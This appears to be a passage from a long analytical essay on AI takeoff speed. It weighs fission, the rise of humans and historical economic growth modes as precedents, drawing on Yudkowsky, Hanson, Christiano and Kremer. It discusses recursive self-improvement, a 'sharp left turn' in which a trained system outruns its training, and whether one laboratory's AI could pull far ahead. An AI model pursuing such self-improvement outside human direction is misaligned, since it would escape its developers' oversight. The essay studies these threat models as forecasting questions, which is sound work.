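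GPT-6 Astra's results contain a more striking jump than any between models. It scored 62.7 per cent in one setup and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent in another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. In the second setup, x was more than 6 higher, a slightly larger gain than six months of new models had achieved. The comparison is rough because a handful of failures can change x greatly when scores are near 100 per cent. Although the two scores do not measure progress over time, they support Yudkowsky's claim that a modest addition to a system can make a very large difference to what it can do.

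Yudkowsky also did better on a forecast from 2021. He put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 16 per cent or more, while Christiano's first guess was below 4 per cent. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This one result is only modest evidence, since neither man thought it likely. Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before AI had a massive effect on the economy, so the result doesn't count against his claim about economic output.

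The abilities that matter for judging takeoff are probably closer to what ARC-AGI-3 measures than to an average over many benchmarks. To run a research project without help, for example, an AI has to get a long series of steps right. If a project has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time finishes about 1 project in 100. At 95 per cent it finishes about 36, and at 99 per cent about 82. An AI that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better at each of these success rates, and the rise would be less abrupt.

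Sudden success of this kind can be predictable, as it was with missiles. In the S-curve, the odds of success multiply by the same factor at every step, even while the success rate is tiny. The odds therefore form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster could extend that line to estimate when success will become as likely as failure. The forecaster would need to know that the AI was really trying, and would need a suitable test early on, with enough attempts to see the first successes. An AI with a success rate of 0.7 per cent will fail all of a hundred attempts about half the time.

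## The rise of humans as a comparison

A nuclear pile shows what can happen when a process passes a threshold, but nuclear devices don't become more intelligent or design better versions of themselves. The growth of intelligence has sped up before. Animals developed brains, one line of apes became humans, and humans went on to farm and build factories. If these were changes in the growth of intelligence itself, there seems to be little need for a comparison from physics.

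People also compare AI to fission for reasons unrelated to speed, such as secrecy among scientists and international control of scarce materials. The comparison could be useful for thinking about arms control even if it is a poor guide to takeoff. Other popular comparisons, including electricity, climate change and contact with aliens, also match AI only in some ways, so it makes sense to test the rise of humans only on what it implies about speed.

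*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects posts in which the two disagree about which past changes to count as precedents. Hanson listed humans displacing chimpanzees, farmers displacing hunters, and industry displacing farming. Yudkowsky replied that farming "sets too low a standard". He counted two successful takeovers, apparently the origin of life and the rise of human brains, and excluded farming and industry. Hanson mostly looked at how fast the economy grew after each change, while Yudkowsky asked what produced the improvements.

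### Yudkowsky's history of improvement

Yudkowsky treats evolution and human thought as processes that find good designs among an enormous number of bad ones. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), he separates the designs from the process that improves them, then asks whether the designs ever changed that process.

| Stage | What finds improvements | What accumulates | Change in the process itself |
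|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Random variation and unequal reproduction | Genes | Rare, such as cells, DNA and sex |
| Animal brains | Learning within one lifetime | Very little, since most of it dies with the animal | None |
| Human culture and science | Human thought | Skills, writing and tools | Better methods of thinking, but the same brain |
| AI that rewrites itself | The AI's own thinking | Its improved design | Potentially everything |

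Natural selection began by accident and works very slowly. Yudkowsky says it needs hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Occasionally, one of its products made it work better. *Life's Story Continues*, another of his posts from the 2008 debate, gives sex as the clearest example, because it produces new combinations of genes. DNA also helped by storing information more reliably. Such changes were rare because natural selection can't favor a trait for its future benefits. Sex would speed up evolution later, but it could spread only if it also benefited organisms within a generation or two.

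Animal brains added a much faster way of learning, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can work out how to build the other's structure. Humans can design almost anything and pass on what they learn through language and writing, so improvements no longer require genetic change. However, the human brain has stayed much the same since the invention of farming. The first person to discover Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, couldn't rebuild their own brain to follow it.

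An AI that could redesign itself would remove this last fixed part. Yudkowsky expected such a process to either stall or take off. The summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likelihood of anything resembling human-scale progress "unbelievably low".

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to testing this idea with people. In 1962, he proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968, the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky's explanation, which *Why AI may not foom* accepts, was that the project was "insufficiently recursive" because it improved the tools but not the brains using them. Both explanations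 fit what happened, so Engelbart's failure doesn't show what would happen if the brains improved too.

Yudkowsky's history explains why AI might break with the past, which a curve drawn through past growth can't do. But it doesn't show how large the break would be. He accepts in *Life's Story Continues* that an innovation can have a huge effect without changing the process of improvement, and that progress can even accelerate exponentially without such a change. So we can't infer much about speed from how much of the process an AI can rewrite unless we also know what it gains from each rewrite. Yudkowsky calls the argument "mere analogic reasoning".

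Yudkowsky's prediction of a stall or a takeoff has also done badly so far. METR found that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, and attributed this mostly to AI, but that is a human-scale speed-up. He could reply that people still direct the research, so nobody has tested a complete loop. That is a fair defence, but the loop seems to be closing in stages, each of which speeds up research somewhat.

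One reason is that modern AI is harder to rewrite than the AI he had in mind. A commenter on his 2008 post *Hard takeoff* objected that he seemed to expect AI to be mostly "written in the code". Today's models get their abilities mainly from billions of numbers set during training, which nobody can edit the way a programmer edits a program. An AI usually has to train a successor to get a better design.

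### From apes to humans

The best-known argument from this history concerns only one step in it:

1. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, which is less than a fifth of one per cent of the history of life.
2. The two species are still genetically very similar. Yudkowsky says in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that they share 95 per cent of their genetic material. (The more familiar figure of almost 99 per cent leaves out stretches of DNA that only one of them has.)
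3. Human brains have the same main parts as chimpanzee brains and are only three or four times as large.
4. Humans have been to the moon, while chimpanzees have never built even a simple machine.
5. So a small change in design can cause an enormous change in ability, and the same could happen with AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares combine this argument with the fission comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. In their account, our ancestors' brains grew larger and better in small steps, just as k in a nuclear pile rises smoothly from below 1 to above it, yet the result changed greatly.

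The argument is alarming partly because AI developers work much faster than evolution. Brain volume took about 1.8 million years to double, on average, between *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, and early *Homo sapiens*. The computing power used to train large AI models has been growing roughly fourfold a year. If a brain three or four times as large were all it took to get from chimpanzees to humans, developers could make the equivalent change in about a year.

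AI models have already grown several times over by the ratio that separates chimpanzee brains from human ones. The supplement lists GPT-2, released in 2019, at about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released in 2023. This 1,200-fold increase equals five or six chimpanzee-to-human increases in a row. Together they made AI far more useful, but no single one produced anything like the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans. Size alone isn't enough in animals either, since some whales have brains several times larger than ours.

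The case for a threshold therefore depends on changes other than size. Yudkowsky probably agrees. In *New report*, his announcement of the 2013 study of returns on cognitive reinvestment, he attributes most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* to better "software". The supplement suggests that the threshold might have been communication, abstract thought or several abilities that all had to be good enough. This makes the argument more plausible but much less useful for forecasting, because nobody knows what to look for.

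### Did better brains get harder to find?

Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to answer the objection that intelligence might get steadily harder to improve. He argues that selection pressure on our ancestors was roughly constant, and that each further gain doesn't seem to have taken exponentially more time. *Why AI may not foom* quotes his figures, which put the human brain at only three times the size expected for a primate with our body size, and the prefrontal cortex at six times. He concludes that returns didn't diminish up to at least the human level and may have risen slightly.

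This would be valuable evidence if selection for intelligence had been constant, but fossils can't show how strong it was at different times. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guesses that language led to politics, which increased the pressure to outwit other people. Even if overall selection was no stronger, more of it would then have acted on intelligence. Returns could have been falling while the effort increased, as happened in semiconductor research.

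*Why AI may not foom* has a different explanation for the apparent lack of diminishing returns. Intelligence may depend on several features whose effects multiply, such as the number of neurons, the connections between them, their speed and the food available to power them. If six features each improve by 20 per cent, their combined effect roughly triples (1.2⁶ is about 3). Evolution could improve all of them, but an AI confined to its existing computers could improve only its software. This is a good reason not to estimate the returns to software research from our ancestors' progress, though an AI with access to chip factories would be less limited.

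### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies to the ape-to-human argument that chimpanzee evolution didn't mainly select for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. He says these abilities overlap only partly with what a chimpanzee needs, so we should not be surprised if simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at them. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay that quotes and examines this reply, calls it the "changing selection pressures argument".

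On this account, such improvements could go unused for millions of years because they did little for an individual's survival. Once circumstances changed and evolution began to favour them, progress could be quick. The jump came from a change in what evolution selected for. If AI developers already reward useful abilities, they will not go through a similar change.

AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. Evolution favoured short-term physical and social success, and it isn't clear that humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. This implies that someone deliberately aiming for human-like success could have produced a creature like a human but somewhat worse, with a brain the size of a chimpanzee's.

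AI so far fits this prediction quite well. Developers train models to program and reason, and models much worse than a human researcher already do a large part of the programming at AI laboratories, while chimpanzees can't program. An AI somewhat below human level therefore seems much more useful than an animal somewhat below human level, as Christiano's reply implies.

AI Impacts also argues that extra computing power shouldn't cause a sudden jump. If more hardware cheaply produced very large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time AI reached any given level. A jump would require that opportunity to appear suddenly, perhaps because somebody found a much better algorithm.

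A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* points out that simple changes to chimpanzees very likely did exist, since humans evolved. The question is whether AI developers would miss similar changes to AI. Developers have a large advantage over evolution because they can plan ahead and look for abilities that will become useful only later. But they concentrate on what they can test or sell, and some abilities may be hard to measure until others have improved.

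The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that AI might take off once it has better long-term memory or can keep learning after training. Both could be powerful improvements, but developers know about them and have strong reasons to work on them, so they are poor examples of neglected abilities. A jump of the kind Christiano describes in apes would more likely come from an ability that nobody thought to train. It is almost impossible to say how probable that is, because the ability would be one that developers had overlooked.

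### Culture may have a threshold of its own

Another reply is that the argument gives individual brains too much credit. AI Impacts notes that humans may owe much of their success to being smarter as a group, through innovations such as language. Yudkowsky claims that humans can build toys a thousand times as neat as anything chimpanzees build. *Why AI may not foom* responds that hunter-gatherers can't build such toys, because they lack what modern people learn through education.

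The dates support this reply. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A baby born 30,000 years ago and raised in a modern family would probably become a fairly ordinary adult. Better brains made rockets possible, but rockets also needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge.

However, culture could have its own threshold. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge without help and passes on a share of everything it knows. Existing knowledge also helps each generation make further discoveries, equal to 5 per cent of that existing knowledge.

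| Share of knowledge passed on | Multiplication per generation | Where knowledge levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.55 | 2.2 units |
| 90 per cent | 0.95 | 20 units |
| 94 per cent | 0.99 | 100 units |
| 96 per cent | 1.01 | It doesn't |

The arithmetic is the same as for a nuclear pile with a steady source of neutrons. If individuals become slightly better at teaching, remembering or understanding others, the species can cross the threshold and keep accumulating knowledge. Chimpanzees also pass on some skills, but a small amount of culture might not help much until individual ability is close to the human level. This is a serious reply to Christiano, because evolution could then have favoured cultural learning for a long time before it brought much benefit.

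Neither individual ability nor culture alone explains the rise of humans. *Why AI may not foom* says that educating apes has produced interesting results but hasn't turned them into engineers. Yudkowsky makes the same point by inviting readers to try telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. A human who grew up without any culture wouldn't become an engineer either.

Crossing this threshold needn't be fast. At a multiplication factor of 1.01, knowledge eventually doubles every 70 generations, or roughly every 1,700 years. The model is only an illustration, but it shows how the rise of humans can include a real threshold and still take a very long time.

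Humans evolved from our common ancestor with chimpanzees over about 260,000 generations of 25 years each. At one generation a month, AI would need more than 20,000 years to go through the same number. AI developers don't wait for random mutations, so there's no reason to expect AI to follow that timetable. But the calculation shows that we can't convert "fast by the standards of evolution" into months or years of AI progress.

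### What carries over to AI

AI also differs most from early humans in culture. The supplement concedes that language and science may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start. *New report* asks how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter, and how much from the one-time gain of starting to accumulate knowledge. If most of it came from that one-time gain, AI has already had much of the benefit, but if most came from better individual thinking, systems that surpass us could still open up a comparable gap.

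AI could also draw on an existing culture, whereas early humans had to create almost everything they learned. An AI that became much better at telling good ideas from bad ones could study that culture selectively, work out how to learn faster and share the results with its copies. This could compress a process that took humans many thousands of years. But current models have already learned a great deal from human culture, so the sudden gain would come only from what they have so far failed to use.

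A more technical version of the argument compares evolution with AI training. Evolution slowly produced humans, who then learned and invented things much faster than evolution could improve them. Training might likewise produce a system that gains abilities much faster than training can add them. Some AI safety researchers call this possibility a "sharp left turn". Quintin Pope rejects this inference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

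There is good reason to doubt that AI progress would accelerate suddenly as human progress did. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Language and teaching removed much of this bottleneck, which allowed a huge one-time acceleration. AI training never had this bottleneck, because developers can copy a trained model exactly and use its output to train the next one.

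AI systems have a smaller version of the bottleneck. Much of what a model works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless somebody saves it or trains on it. If AI systems could keep these lessons and combine what millions of copies had learned, progress might speed up considerably. But developers already preserve some of this knowledge, so removing the rest of the bottleneck would be a smaller change than the invention of language.

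The rise of humans is also an uncertain guide to whether one AI project would leave the others behind. Chimpanzees couldn't copy human language or tools, so humans kept almost all the benefits. Hanson argues that rivals gain more from an innovation when information leaks between them, and he thinks such leaks have become much more common. AI laboratories can hire each other's staff and study each other's papers and products. A lead could still last if the best AI did its research in secret, but that depends on what the laboratory hides and how quickly others can catch up.

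Even if the ape-to-human threshold was real, we have only one example of it. Only a species that had crossed the threshold could wonder about it, so we can't infer from our existence how often gradual improvements to a brain lead to such a large change. This example makes it reasonable to think that smooth progress in AI could have sudden consequences. But it doesn't favour either a hard or a gradual takeoff, because AI already has much of the culture that early humans lacked, and we can't tell from the pace of evolution how long any remaining threshold would take to cross.

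## Farming, industry and earlier changes in the rate of growth

Humans evolved only once, but economic growth has sped up at least twice since then, first with farming and later with industry. Economists can roughly measure these changes, but nobody can measure the difference between a chimpanzee and a person in the same way. If AI brings another such change, the earlier ones may show how fast it would be and whether it would come suddenly.

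### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the estimates came from the economic historian Brad DeLong, who derived the early ones from population figures. People lived close to subsistence for most of history, so population is a fair guide to output.

Hanson proposes that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time, then switches to a much faster one. He calls each period a growth mode. His preferred fit has three modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier stage.

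| What grew | Doubling time | When it began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152-fold |
| Farming economy | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246-fold |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144-fold |

The last row looks odd because Hanson put the doubling time of the world economy in 2000 at about 15 years. His formula allows two modes to overlap. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so he found a sharp change from hunting to farming. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made better farm tools, so he found a much slower change from farming to industry, which the economy was still going through.

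Hanson suggests that faster growth didn't start earlier because each mode needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. A new mode can then exist on a small scale inside the old economy, already growing at its own faster rate. The number of scientific journals, for example, doubled every 15 years from about 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

### How fast would the next mode be?

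Hanson assumes the next speed-up would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. His 6.3-year doubling time is about 329 weeks. Dividing this by the earlier speed-up factors of 246, 152 and 144 gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.2 and 2.3 weeks, which match his figures apart from rounding.

The three answers are close together, but they depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hanson also tried adding four exponentials, which fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. But this curve gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and splits its rise into two smaller steps. On this curve, the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years.

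Hanson's later figures have a similar problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he gives doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years, so the speed-ups are about 250-fold and 60-fold. He concludes that the economy would soon double every week to a month, but another speed-up of either size would cut the 15-year doubling time to only about three weeks or three months. His answer is roughly what the older figure of 6.3 years would give.

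The world economy has also grown more slowly than the 6.3-year figure implies. Hanson's formula gives the average of the old and new growth rates halfway through a transition, so the economy should have been growing at about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020. Official statistics show growth closer to 3 or 3.5 per cent since 2000. They may miss some of the gains from new products, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

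The simpler sum of exponentials did better than Hanson's preferred formula in a test he ran. Using only data up to 1900, the simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred formula predicted 22-fold. Output in his data actually grew 37-fold.

If a new mode is already present inside the old economy, something should be growing at its rate today. The stock of AI chips, which has been doubling about once a year, is a reasonable candidate. The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's computing for coding agents amounts to a doubling every four weeks. But the company achieved it partly by giving agents a larger share of its computing, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. Hanson warns that fast-growing processes almost always slow down as they run up against the size of the whole economy. A doubling time of about a year therefore seems easier to defend than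 one of two weeks. Hanson is also cautious in the abstract of his final version, where he writes that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days.

### Fast for everyone

Hanson is usually considered a gradualist, but the change he describes would be extremely fast. Hanson's 2008 article estimates that if the change were as smooth as the Industrial Revolution, the world economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. In two more years it might grow a millionfold.

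Whether the shift to a new growth mode counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's output test depends on the new doubling time. Suppose output now doubles every 15 years and the transition is as smooth as the industrial one in Hanson's formula. If output in the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, it grows by just under half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, so takeoff counts as fast. With a doubling time of one month, output slightly more than doubles in those four years, and takeoff counts as slow.

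Hanson expects the world economy to grow this fast, not one AI system. He argues that no improvement confined to a single sector could cause such growth, because farming, energy, transport and construction are each a small part of a rich economy. Even extraordinary advances in nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of equipment for manufacturing, which he puts at less than 10 per cent of American output. Human labour is different because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries.

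He compares the tasks people do to land and the tasks machines do to a rising sea. For a long time the water covers only a little land at once. But if many human jobs need about the same level of ability, they form a wide plateau, and a small further rise floods all of it.

Growth would then speed up because companies could build machine workers much faster than people can raise and train children. Those workers would also get cheaper as computers did, and faster economic growth would lead to more work on improving computers. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people. Hanson's comparison therefore gives little reason to doubt a quick takeoff, but considerably more reason to doubt a local one.

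### Kremer's continuous acceleration

The economist Michael Kremer explains the same history without separate modes. The simplest model of Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, works as follows:

1. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast.
2. Better technology lets the same land feed more people, and population soon rises to the new limit.
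3. So the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

This is the growth equation with population in place of A and p equal to 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth accelerates continuously, with no particular moment at which it switches to a faster mode.

Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates from one million BC onwards. He found that annual population growth, in per cent, was about 0.52 times the population in billions. Population alone explained 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates in his simplest test, and 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight.

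Starting from three billion people in 1960, the same rule would make population infinite by about 2023. Growth instead began to slow around 1970. In Kremer's fuller model, growth eventually slows because people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

The feedback weakened because extra output stopped producing extra people. AI could restore the feedback if AI systems can do research, because a richer economy can pay for more of them whatever happens to birth rates.

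Kremer's most interesting evidence comes from regions that lost contact with one another when the sea rose after the last ice age. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster.

| Region | Area in million square kilometres | Population around 1500 | People per square kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
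| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in the same order as their size, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that scale matters, but weak evidence for his exact rule. The regions also differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

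### Jumps or a smooth curve

On Hanson's account, growth can stay steady for centuries and then speed up more than a hundredfold, so steady growth today gives little assurance that it will stay steady. On Kremer's account, growth would become increasingly abnormal over many years before it became extreme.

Hanson's curves fit the data much better than a hyperbola does. The best hyperbola he found had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. But each of his models has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola needs only two or three. Kremer tested directly for a break in 1800 and found none in his full data, though one can appear if the data stop in 1960.

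AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also supports a smooth acceleration, though a milder one than Kremer's. It estimates that each doubling of the world economy has multiplied the amount added per year by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, so p is between 1.5 and 1.75. But extrapolating such a trend can mislead. The paper's forecast based on growth between AD 1 and 500 has the economy becoming infinite sometime between 1700 and 2000.

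### Problems with the prehistoric figures

Most of the data behind both accounts are very poor. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He finds almost no evidence that growth was accelerating hyperbolically before the Industrial Revolution, and thinks a single transition around that time explains the record at least as well.

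Kremer's population figures for the years since 10,000 BC come mainly from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History*. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane, in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, calls the atlas's pre-1500 numbers for most countries "little more than guesses". Hanson's data have the same weakness, because DeLong also relied on the atlas.

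An error in one population estimate can reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. In Kremer's table, population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, so the average doubling time fell from about 1,850 years before AD 1 to 1,130 years afterwards. If the population in AD 1 was really 255 million, 50% higher, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, and growth would have slowed down.

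Even less evidence supports Hanson's hunting mode. It depends mainly on estimates of about 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million in 750,000 BC and 4 million at the end of the ice age. The two earliest estimates come from a genetic study that could not rule out exponential growth, which is much weaker evidence than finding it.

The population data may also reflect the assumptions of McEvedy and Jones, who compiled it. Kremer thought they pictured population as rising after a great invention and then levelling off until the next one. This reassured him, because such an assumption would make his smooth curve harder to find in the data. But it could also make the data look more like Hanson's growth modes than actual population growth did.

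In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson grants that the early data are "pretty poor" and looks to archaeology for evidence. His model implies that growth sped up smoothly between about 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, with no sudden leap in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cites signs of stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. These findings count against a sudden leap, but a continuous acceleration like Kremer's would also explain them. They are also somewhat at odds with Hanson's original paper, which found that farming arrived abruptly.

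In a reply to Garfinkel, Christiano accepts that the figures between AD 1 and 1500 are too noisy to use. He still prefers continuous acceleration because it is the simpler hypothesis and the better data after 1500 clearly show growth accelerating. This is a fair argument against three clean exponentials but a weaker one against Garfinkel's single transition, which could have taken several centuries and would look like acceleration while it lasted.

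Christiano also grants that AI could produce an apparent jump in growth without any break, if an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two while it was still small. He thinks even this is unlikely to be abrupt enough to fail his output test.

### Past trends or causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether past growth is a suitable guide to AI, so better data would not have settled their argument. In a 2008 post, "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson argued that people understand a new event by treating it as a case of something more general, such as growth or innovation, and that they should rely on general ideas that have already worked on past cases. In his view, anyone can invent a new theory about AI, but it is hard to judge one that nobody has tried on anything else.

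Yudkowsky replied in "Whence Your Abstractions?" that human brains, which hardly changed, were the cause of all the past cases. The trend may therefore not hold once AI does the thinking.

His 2013 study of returns on cognitive reinvestment connects this to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data can disappear when a new policy changes the behaviour that produced it. In the 1960s, for example, high inflation seemed to go with low unemployment. The pattern broke down in the 1970s, when people expected inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

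Yudkowsky's objection is a serious problem for Hanson's forecast. Both economic transitions in Hanson's sample happened with the same human brains, so neither shows what happens when the thinker improves. Brains did change during the earliest stage he considers, but only through natural selection.

But the objection gives a reason to expect the trend to break, not to expect growth to end up above it. Kremer's curve broke when people began having fewer children, and growth then fell below the trend. Yudkowsky's causal account also needs testing, and so far AI has sped up AI research without the sharp break he expected.

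### Would one project pull ahead?

Hanson's case against a local takeoff also relies on how innovation usually works. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement to one part makes the tractor only slightly better. He adds in a 2008 article that most improvements come from the people who build and use things, not from research laboratories. Progress in a system as large as the world economy is therefore the sum of many small gains by many people, and a single project would produce only a tiny share of the improvements it needed.

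Hanson had a similar answer to the idea that feedback makes AI special. "Fund UberTool?", the first post in his collected debate with Yudkowsky, describes tools that help people improve other tools, which in turn help improve the first ones. Loops like this are a normal part of economic growth, and usually no single company captures the benefits.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI could make its own improvements instead of buying them from others. He also expected AI systems to differ so much in design that one could not easily use another's improvements. Modern AI is closer to Hanson's picture in this respect, because the leading models have broadly similar architectures and a good idea from one laboratory often works at another. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's review on the grounds that it could give rivals a roadmap, which would be a concern only if rivals could use Anthropic's ideas.

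On the other hand, a few laboratories now make most of the advances at the frontier and can keep them secret. Kremer's comparison of regions shows how much isolation can matter. Societies in the Old World could exchange inventions over thousands of years, while Tasmania received none. Kremer reports that Tasmanians even lost the ability to make bone tools.

At Hanson's growth rates, one AI laboratory could get far ahead of the others without ten thousand years of isolation. If the leaders double every month, a follower that copies their ideas a year late will be about 4,000 times behind. Hanson's forecast therefore weakens his argument about locality, unless ideas also start to spread much faster. They might, because copying software takes far less time than building a factory, but we can't tell from past growth whether they would.

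Even a change that spreads widely can leave most people behind. In Hanson's account of farming, a few of the world's 4 million hunters settled down, and their descendants multiplied so quickly that farmers soon made up most of humanity. No single village took over the world, but people who went on hunting gained little from that.

### Applying the same tests to fission

The fission comparison does well on Hanson's test in one way, because physicists have checked the arithmetic of multiplication factors on many reactors and epidemiologists use similar arithmetic for infectious diseases. Hanson's evidence is two economic transitions and a lot of doubtful data. But these successes don't show how strong the feedback loop in AI research is or how long each round takes.

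Kremer's history is a closer precedent because it describes a loop in which ideas led to more inventors, who produced more ideas. If he is right, this loop made the population grow faster than exponentially for hundreds of thousands of years, but for nearly all of that time growth was far too slow for anyone to notice.

Yudkowsky's objection to Hanson's growth curves also applies to the nuclear pile, since neutrons don't improve the pile that produces them. He has said that he wasn't arguing by analogy, but in that case we can't use the pile to predict how AI will grow, any more than Hanson's curves.

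Like fission, Hanson's explanation of growth modes involves a critical size. But his threshold applies to the whole economy rather than to a single object like Fermi's pile of graphite and uranium in Chicago.

Fission is a particularly poor guide to whether an intelligence explosion would stay within one laboratory. A chain reaction stays inside one pile because of how neutrons behave, and AI research has no equivalent restriction. A pile that loses neutrons to its surroundings has fewer left to continue the reaction, whereas a laboratory can still use an idea that has leaked. The laboratory loses some of its lead, but it may later benefit from what its rivals do with the idea.
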